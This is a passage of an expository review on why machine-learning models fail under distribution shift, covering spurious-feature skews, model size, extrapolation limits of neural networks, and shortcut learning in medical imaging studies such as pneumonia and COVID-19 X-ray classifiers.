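Simplicity bias does not explain every case either. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that should be easy. A linear rule on the stable features always gives the right answer. The spurious feature has only two values and is sometimes wrong. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature, and the researchers traced this to two properties of the training data.

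They call one of them a geometric skew. It concerns the max-margin classifier, which is the rule that separates the training cases with the widest gap. An equivalent description is that it uses the smallest weights that still give every training case a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Ordinary training of a linear classifier moves towards this rule if it runs long enough. The argument then goes as follows:

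1. In real image data, separating more cases takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in two standard image collections and suspect that larger samples include more of the difficult cases.
2. Conflict cases are rare, so separating them with the stable features alone takes much smaller weights than separating all the cases that way.
3. A classifier can therefore economize. It puts some weight on the spurious feature, which takes care of the many agreeing cases, and uses the stable features mainly to get the few conflict cases right.
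4. The combination needs smaller weights overall than the stable features would need on their own, so it is the max-margin rule.

Let r be the size of the weights needed for the conflict cases divided by the size needed for all cases, using only stable features. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the spurious feature lowers a case's score by 2w, so the model misclassifies a case that scored 1 once w is above 0.5. The formula guarantees that w is above 0.5 when r is below 1/16. When conflict cases are nearly as common as agreeing ones, r is close to 1 and w has to be close to 0.

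Li's noiseless example has no geometric skew, because the stable feature differs between cases only in sign. The same weight on that feature separates ten cases or ten thousand equally well, so using the spurious feature doesn't reduce the weight needed. Photographs of birds vary far more, and some are much harder to classify than others.

The other property is a statistical skew, which can make a model rely on the spurious feature even when the max-margin rule gives it no weight. Suppose the feature is right in 90 percent of the training cases. At the start of training, every case has about the same loss and so affects the weights about equally. The cases where the spurious feature is right raise its weight and the rest lower it, for a net effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a stable feature that is always right. The spurious feature therefore gains a lot of weight in the first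 steps.

Later training steps reduce the spurious feature's influence relative to the stable features, but very slowly, because the updates shrink as the model fits the data better. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this relative influence declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In practice, people stop training long before the influence is gone.

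To test whether a statistical skew alone makes neural networks rely on a spurious feature, researchers made two copies of an image set and added a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundary separates the classes, so they create a statistical skew without a geometric one. Networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

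In these easy tasks, a linear model relies on the spurious feature only if the data have at least one of the two skews. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend that claim to realistic tasks, where they expect failure to have many other causes, and they doubt that one remedy would work for all of them.

Scarce data may make several of these problems worse at once. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a class has few training images, they often share a setting, as when nearly all the speedboats are on open sea. They trained one network on a balanced image collection and another on a version in which some classes were rare, then compared maps of the image regions that contributed most to each prediction. The maps were similar for common classes but differed for rare ones. This evidence is indirect, since a difference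 between two networks does not prove that either uses a shortcut.

### Larger models

Larger models can still rely on a spurious feature even when rare conflict cases are given more weight in training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained models of increasing size, weighting each case by the inverse of its group's share so that all four groups counted equally.

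On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the test images in its worst group. Networks large enough to classify every training image correctly misclassified more than 60 percent. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, and the best model with no training errors had 42.4 percent. Average error fell as the models grew on both data sets, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

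Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by memorization. A small model cannot memorize individual images, so heavily weighted conflict cases force it towards a rule that works for every group. A large model can use the background and memorize the few exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. This brings the training error to zero but does not help with new waterbirds on land. A large model could also use the birds' appearance and memorize the images in which the bird is hard to identify. If those images outnumber the conflict cases, this takes more memorizing and larger weights. Training tends towards the solution with smaller weights, which in that case is the background shortcut, as with the geometric skew.

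If this explanation is right, removing cases where the spurious feature agrees with the label should help, because it leaves fewer difficult images to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of the CelebA training data and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network trained with weighting on the full data.

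*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) later narrowed the finding by studying ordinary training without group weights, which is usual when nobody has identified the spurious feature. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting tested. Among networks pretrained on another large data set, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. On Waterbirds, going from a pretrained network with 18 layers to one with 152 reduced worst-group error by about 18 percent. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who had found that ordinary training gave such poor worst-group accuracy at every size that large models could not do much worse.

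LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally helped only when combined with a suitable method of balancing the classes, meaning the possible answers rather than the groups. In Waterbirds, which has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, discarding landbirds to balance the classes also removed many of the scarce landbirds on water, which lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, showing the network blond people more often avoided this problem, but worst-group accuracy collapsed over a long training run, probably because the network had memorized the few blond men it was shown repeatedly. The effect of model size therefore depends on both the training method and the model's pretraining.

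### Features that do not predict the answer

All of these explanations assume that the feature causing the failure predicts the answer in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks also learn features unrelated to the answer and can fail when those features change. Such features are not spurious in the sense used so far, and a model that has learned them is not using a shortcut.

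They prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. In their setup, the stable features determine the answer perfectly, and the background features are independent of it. Suppose the background feature is overall brightness, which is usually positive in the training images, whether they show cows or camels. During training, each unit comes to respond almost entirely to one class, such as cows. Whenever a unit responds to a cow, the update strengthens its connection to every feature in the image, including brightness. Images of camels would cancel this out by weakening the connection to brightness, but the unit outputs zero for them, so they don't change its weights.

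The unit now responds to the sum of cow features and brightness. If the cow features contribute 1 and brightness contributes 0.6, the total is 1.6. In images where brightness has the opposite sign, the total is 0.4. A larger change in brightness would bring the total below zero, and the unit would stop responding to cows. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network has almost no error on the training source but a substantial error after the shift. In a linear network, both classes contribute to every update, so their effects on the background features cancel and the problem does not arise.

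In their first experiment on larger networks, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and similar models, using the same designs but a narrower set of images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, stays unusually accurate under distribution shift. The copies did about as well as the originals in-distribution, but on tests based on ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. They did worse still on two other benchmarks. If spurious correlations in the representations had caused this loss of robustness, the originals should have been less robust too.

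That argument counts against one explanation but doesn't establish contamination. The copies had matched the originals only on the narrower set of images, and two networks can agree on those images yet differ on others for reasons unrelated to brightness or ReLU units. Zhang and colleagues report signs of the mechanism in large networks, including units that respond to only a few classes, but they acknowledge that their proof covers only a simple architecture and two classes.

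A shortcut also explains the Waterbirds results better than contamination does. The network had seen every kind of test background in training, yet its errors were concentrated on images whose background pointed to the wrong answer. The two problems can occur together, but balancing the groups affects them differently. In Waterbirds, balancing removes the correlation between bird and background, whereas the network in Zhang and colleagues' setup fails even though there is no correlation to remove.

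## Extrapolation beyond the range of the data

A model that relies on no spurious features can still fail on a case outside the range of its training data. For a single feature, such as drug dose, interpolation means predicting between the smallest and largest values in the data, and extrapolation means predicting outside that range. If a trial tested doses from 0 to 10 milligrams, a prediction for 7 milligrams is interpolation and a prediction for 40 is extrapolation.

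A correlation can also break within the range of the data, which is a different problem from extrapolation. Suppose a patient takes 7 milligrams with another medicine that blocks the drug's absorption. The dose is within the range tested, but it no longer has the effect it had in the trial. Testing doses up to 50 milligrams would help predict the drug's effect on the patient who takes 40, but not on this one. A patient who takes 40 milligrams with the other medicine presents both problems.

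A case with several features can be new even when each feature is within its usual range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. If the animal's shape is scored as +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, and the background as +1 for desert and −1 for pasture, every training image is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A rule that uses the shape and a rule that uses the background give the same labels for all of these images, but different labels for a camel on grass, at (1, −1). For that image, the correlation breaks and the model also has to extrapolate. The Waterbirds training set, by contrast, already included the rare combinations.

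The camel on grass is not on the line through the two training points. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) calls prediction off that line "hyperpolation" and reserves "extrapolation" for points on the line but beyond the training points. In both cases, as in interpolation, infinitely many functions fit the data, and people choose among them by smoothness, simplicity or a prior belief about the function's shape.

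### A dose-response curve

Suppose the true response to a dose d is 100d/(d + 10), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100. A researcher who doesn't know this formula measures the response at doses of 0, 5 and 10, and gets 0, 33.3 and 50. The quadratic through those three points is 8.33d − 0.333d².

| Dose | True response | Quadratic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
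| 8 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| 15 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 71.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 80.0 | −200 |

Up to a dose of 10 the quadratic stays within about 1.4 points of the truth. At 40 it is off by 280 points, and a negative response may not even mean anything. The error has an exact formula:

truth − prediction = d(d − 5)(d − 10) / (3(d + 10))

The error is zero at the three measured doses and small between them. Beyond a dose of 10, every factor in the numerator grows, and the data do not limit the error.

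With two more measurements, at doses of 2.5 and 7.5, we could fit a fourth-degree polynomial through all five points. Its largest error between 0 and 10 is 0.05, but it predicts −1,480 at a dose of 40. A held-out test on doses between 0 and 10 would show a large improvement, even though the error at 40 had grown more than fivefold.

### Neural networks outside their data

A ReLU network with one input computes a curve made of straight pieces. Training puts the bends where the data are curved, and the final piece continues forever past the last bend. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The true curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a network that matches it there continues along roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps widening. The dose curve has a slope of 2.5 at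 a dose of 10, so a network that extrapolated this way would predict 125 at a dose of 40. That is much closer to the true value than −200 but still 45 points too high.

Xu and colleagues proved a more general version. Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction v, each further step of length h changes the prediction by about β·h, where β depends on v and the training data. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitesimally small. In experiments on ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, often starting close to the data.

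Such a network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training or restricted inputs to positive values, errors outside the training data were much larger. This also explains the camel example, since a collection without camels on grass leaves a direction uncovered.

Networks with other activation functions fail differently. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units on x², its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because a sigmoid's output levels off at both ends. The predictions of a network of GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models, grew roughly linearly on both sides. At x = 200 it predicted 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000.

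Even with the activation function fixed, the data may not determine how a neural network extrapolates. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a network from 1,000 random starting points and tested it on extrapolation. The typical error ranged from about 29 to 185, depending on the starting point.

Neural networks trained on images or text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that is the average answer in the training data, and for a classifier it is each class's share of the training cases. The tendency appeared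 across eight datasets, including one in which the inputs shifted from photographs of objects to sketches of them.

A neural network's output tends to move toward a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. One proposed explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to the patterns in its training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are constants added whatever the input, and together these produce roughly the best single answer to give for every input.

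Models do not always drift towards the constant. A model that estimated age from photographs of faces did so when Kang and colleagues blurred the images, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the model was still relying on a shortcut for images far from the training data.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while in Kang and colleagues' theory the inputs stay bounded in size but their pattern changes. Rocha and colleagues expect straight-line growth from networks with few inputs, an unrestricted numerical output and no normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. A classifier's probabilities, by contrast, cannot exceed 1. Normalization does not seem essential for the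 drift towards a constant, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without it. The predictions of a model that estimates a response from a dose will therefore probably continue in a straight line, while those of an image classifier given blurred or noisy pictures will more often drift towards a constant.

When a model's predictions drift toward a constant, whether the failure is safe depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues set up a ten-class task that scored a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −4 and an abstention 0. A guess made without seeing the image scores −3.5 on average, so abstaining is best. A model trained to predict these scores abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its constant was the proportion of each class in the training data, and abstention was not one of the classes. Rocha and colleagues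 consider this drift more dangerous in one respect than producing absurd values, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion.

### Whether almost every prediction is extrapolation

With many features, the usual substitute for a range is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training cases. For two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

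The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. The outermost 5 percent of the radius holds about 10 percent of the area of a disc, but over 99 percent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball of very high dimension d, a new point will probably be inside the hull only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion.

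They found the same pattern in real images, using features from a trained network and about a million ImageNet training images. The share of test images inside the hull was 90 percent with 10 features, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30. They conclude that successful models extrapolate all the time, so knowing whether data fall inside the hull does little to predict whether a model will generalize, and they call for better definitions of extrapolation.

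In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the relevant space has far fewer dimensions. He found that compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer to 4 or 8 numbers preserved the network's accuracy on two standard image sets. In that space, nearly all test images were inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and showed that common compression methods produce pictures that no longer show this.

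Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test image's distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether the image was inside the hull. He could compare images inside and outside the hull because, with 16 numbers per image instead of 8, only about half the test images were inside. An image just outside the hull was likely to be classified correctly, while one inside it but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which accepts the hull definition of extrapolation, likewise describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited".

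The hull definition is clear and the calculations based on it are sound, but it is a poor guide to when a model will fail. The biopsy classifier did well on held-out images and failed on later images from other batches, although both sets were almost certainly outside the hull of its training images. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If a trial tested only doses of 0 to 10 and 90 to 100, a dose of 50 would count as interpolation, though the trial tested nothing near it. Distance to the data handles that case better, but neither measure can detect when a familiar-looking feature no longer relates to the outcome as it did in training.

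### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to problems Kepler's description does not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

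Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

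In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's force predictions implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

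This experiment shows that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a law that carries over to a related task. It does not show that the orbit predictions fail outside the training range, because the test systems came from the same simulator. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was asking only whether models had made the leap from prediction to such a law so far, not whether they could.

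Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances or a force that depends on them.

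They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using plain numerical coordinates and adding some noise to the inputs to make the models more robust. A model given the previous 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less precisely, while a model given only two positions did the reverse. The model given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would pick Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse.

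This is good evidence that the original result depended on the setup. It is weaker evidence that a transformer can discover Newton's law by itself. The restriction to two positions came from the researchers, who knew that Newton's equation needs no more. It also makes the result less surprising, because the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)²

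In these simulations the acceleration is the force per unit of mass, so a model given only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can only find quantities that researchers already know to look for. They speculate that a model must learn the mechanism to predict radically new situations, but they did not test their models on any.

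### What licenses extrapolation

The three measurements in the dose example don't determine the response at 40, because the quadratic and the true curve both pass through all of them. Suppose a pharmacologist knows that the drug works by occupying a limited number of binding sites, so that the response has the form Ad/(d + B). The measurements at 5 and 10 then give A = 100 and B = 10, and the prediction at 40 is 80, which is correct. Errors still grow with distance from the data. If the measurement at 10 had been 52 instead of 50, the prediction at 40 would have been about 90.

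Rocha and colleagues state two conditions for this kind of success. The model must be able to represent the true mechanism exactly, and the data must be sufficient to distinguish that mechanism from the other functions the model can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, the network will not continue the pattern.

People can also build part of the mechanism into a network. Xu and colleagues studied problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph, where an algorithm repeatedly adds distances and keeps the smallest total. If the network's design already includes taking the smallest total, the network only has to learn a linear function, and ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well. Networks designed this way worked on larger graphs than any in training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning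 Systems* (2026) similarly describes a network that modelled the orbit of Mars fairly accurately once it started from assumptions like Kepler's.

Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine their values further out. For suitable models trained on inputs between −1 and 1, they prove that the error can shrink towards zero even on inputs between −ω and ω, as the number of training cases grows and if the measurements are free of noise. The allowed distance depends on the function's smoothness. At one of the learning rates they consider, the condition is

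(ζ³ − 1) × B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here ε is a fixed allowance and B is a total over all the inputs, which is smaller for smoother functions. Extending the range by 10 percent makes the first factor about 2.8, and doubling the range makes it about 51, so doubling requires B to be about 18 times smaller than the 10 percent extension does.

Adcock and colleagues point out that the solutions of many equations in physics and engineering are known to be this smooth. We know this from analysing the equations, because no finite set of measurements can show that a function stays smooth beyond the measured range. Similarly, the pharmacologist's data can't show that the formula holds at untested doses. The formula predicts a response of 80 at a dose of 40, even if that dose damages the liver.

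## Medical diagnosis: what the models relied on and how they failed

Hospitals use different scanners, treat different patients and keep records differently, so each one is a separate environment. A model trained on data from one or two hospitals can learn to predict disease from any of these local characteristics. Some of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays, probably because large collections of them are public.

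### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to find signs of pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

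At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC compares pairs made up of one sick and one healthy patient. By a rough count from the published figures, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH in nearly three-quarters of these pairs, so a model could rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital.

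Knowing which hospital patients came from does not help a network tell sick from healthy patients within the same hospital. Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's data did about as well on that hospital's own patients (0.802 and 0.750), so training on both added almost nothing to the network's ability to distinguish sick from healthy patients within either one.

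The pooled network still scored higher in Indiana than the two single-hospital networks, which reached 0.756 and 0.725. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. But it suggests that the pooled network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly because the first number was inflated, and that a hospital in Indiana would have done no worse with the pooled network than with either of the others.

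To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflation, Zech and his colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
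| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. The further apart the two hospitals' rates were, the higher the internal score and the lower the Indiana score. The Indiana scores are again imprecise, but the internal scores leave little doubt that the networks were using the patient's hospital to predict the diagnosis.

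A network trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

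A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only after they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent).

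The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, and perhaps some of the lost accuracy, therefore came from different definitions of pneumonia rather than medical differences.

### Chest drains, ink and knees

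Testing a model at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the correlation behind it is weaker or absent there. Such a test can miss a model's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues pointed out that many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain, and in 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a model that recognized collapsed lungs by the drain.

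Such a model could score well in external validation and still miss untreated patients. To catch the error, evaluators must score the patients without drains separately, which requires knowing who had one. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* uses the term "hidden stratification" for a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and reports gaps of more than 20 percent in some cases.

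Doctors tend to mark or measure the moles that worry them, so surgical ink and rulers in skin images can also become cues for melanoma. Winkler and colleagues studied the effect of ink on a classifier in 2019. Hill and colleagues gave a more extreme example in 2024, with models that predicted people's diet from X-rays of their knees. Knee X-rays presumably contain little information about diet. When a model succeeds at a task like that, the most likely explanation is that something else in the image, such as signs of which clinic or machine produced it, correlates with the answer.

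### COVID-19 models and their patchwork data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had few images of infected patients, so they often took the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in Li's two-feature model.

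DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. The positive cases were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative cases were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The model did very well on held-out images from this collection but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

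They then trained a model on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. This model also did well on held-out images from the same collection and poorly on the other collection. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and these differences were apparently enough to create shortcuts.

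The study checked two other possible causes of the poor results on outside data. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two collections also defined positive cases differently. Images from journals tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. Counting Spanish cases as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

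Maps of the pixels that most influenced the model often highlighted the markers labeling the patient's left and right sides, whose style differed between the sources. The most direct evidence came from editing the images. When the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of those swaps had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19-positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

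The networks did detect some signs of disease. When a second kind of network altered negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues estimate that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the model's performance. Half of that performance disappeared on outside data. Part of the rest could be due to shortcuts that work in both collections, because in both, patients in the positive images were positioned differently from those in the negative images. This is an inference about what the model could have used, but it shows why a good external score does not prove that a model has learned to detect the disease.

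According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable radiology models, and shortcuts were a major reason. The presence of shortcuts seems to depend partly on who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals curated. One of those three supplied the positive cases for DeGrave's Spanish data, and a collection free of those two shortcuts can still acquire new ones when it is combined with another.

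Performance can also fall within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year longer, into January 2022. Vaccines and new variants arrived in that time and the disease may have looked different, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the model relied on a shortcut.

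### Fingerprints of a scanner

Even hospitals that use the same equipment may face these problems. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four scanners of the same make and model used for photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound produced as the tissue absorbs the light. Each scanner had its own pattern of noise, faulty sensors or laser energy.

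The researchers had images of the calves of 295 people, taken with two scanners. About half had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The researchers corrected the images for every scanner fault they knew how to remove, but a neural network could still identify the scanner that produced an image, with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 even when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1 percent of the image area.

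Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, so models were likely to rely on the scanner instead when it correlated with the diagnosis. The researchers varied this correlation across training sets and measured it with a coefficient φ that runs from −1 to 1, much like ρ in Li's model. If both scanners and both diagnoses are equally common, a φ of 0.5 means that three in four people imaged on one scanner are ill, compared with one in four on the other.

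A network trained at that strength did well as long as the test data had the same link or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed. It also tended to classify people as ill on one scanner and healthy on the other. With a perfect link in training, the diagnosis depended entirely on the scanner. The bias was already present at a strength of 0.25, where the split is only about 62 to 38 percent. A study could easily have that imbalance by accident if one clinic recruits more patients and another more healthy volunteers.

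The network trained on data with no link between scanner and diagnosis kept a stable AUC on every test set, even though the scanner was still easy to identify and parts of the network continued to encode it. Bender and colleagues removed the link by leaving people out of the training data, which is a significant loss when there are only 295 to begin with. Recruiting ill and healthy people in equal proportions on each scanner would avoid that loss.

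The scanners in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so scanners of the same version might be harder to tell apart. The researchers also created the links themselves, so the experiment shows how a link of a given strength affects a network, but not how often real photoacoustic studies contain one.

### Cancer biomarkers in tissue slides

Pathologists routinely stain thin slices of a tumour and examine them under a microscope. Doctors also need to know the tumour's biomarkers, molecular features such as a mutation in a particular gene, because some drugs work only on tumours with a particular biomarker. Finding biomarkers usually takes a separate laboratory test. Many research groups have trained networks to predict them from the stained slide alone, which would be faster and cheaper.

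In 2026 Muhammad Dawood and colleagues published a study of such networks, covering 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Its main finding is that the networks often respond to the combined appearance of several features that occur together instead of the biomarker they are supposed to detect. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the reviewers' objections, the researchers' replies and many of the results.

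In some colorectal tumours, the machinery that repairs copying errors in DNA has broken down, and errors build up in short repeated stretches. This condition is called microsatellite instability (MSI). MSI-high tumours often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene, which other colorectal tumours seldom have. A network trained to detect the BRAF mutation can therefore score well by detecting MSI instead.

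In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 100 are MSI-high. Half of those have the BRAF mutation, compared with 5 percent of the other 900. A network that detects MSI perfectly but no other sign of the BRAF mutation would predict the mutation with an AUC of 0.74. Within either group alone, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

MSI-high tumours tend to respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat BRAF-mutated tumours with drugs that block the mutated protein and related signals. If a patient has only one of these biomarkers, a network that confuses the two could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

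Dawood and colleagues tested for this confusion by splitting patients into subgroups. They scored the BRAF networks separately on MSI-high tumours and on the others, and scored the MSI networks separately on tumours with and without the BRAF mutation. Performance dropped substantially in both cases. They repeated the test with other pairs of biomarkers, and also split patients by the total number of mutations in the tumour and by its grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. They used permutation tests, which compare a result with results from randomly shuffled data, to help rule out chance.

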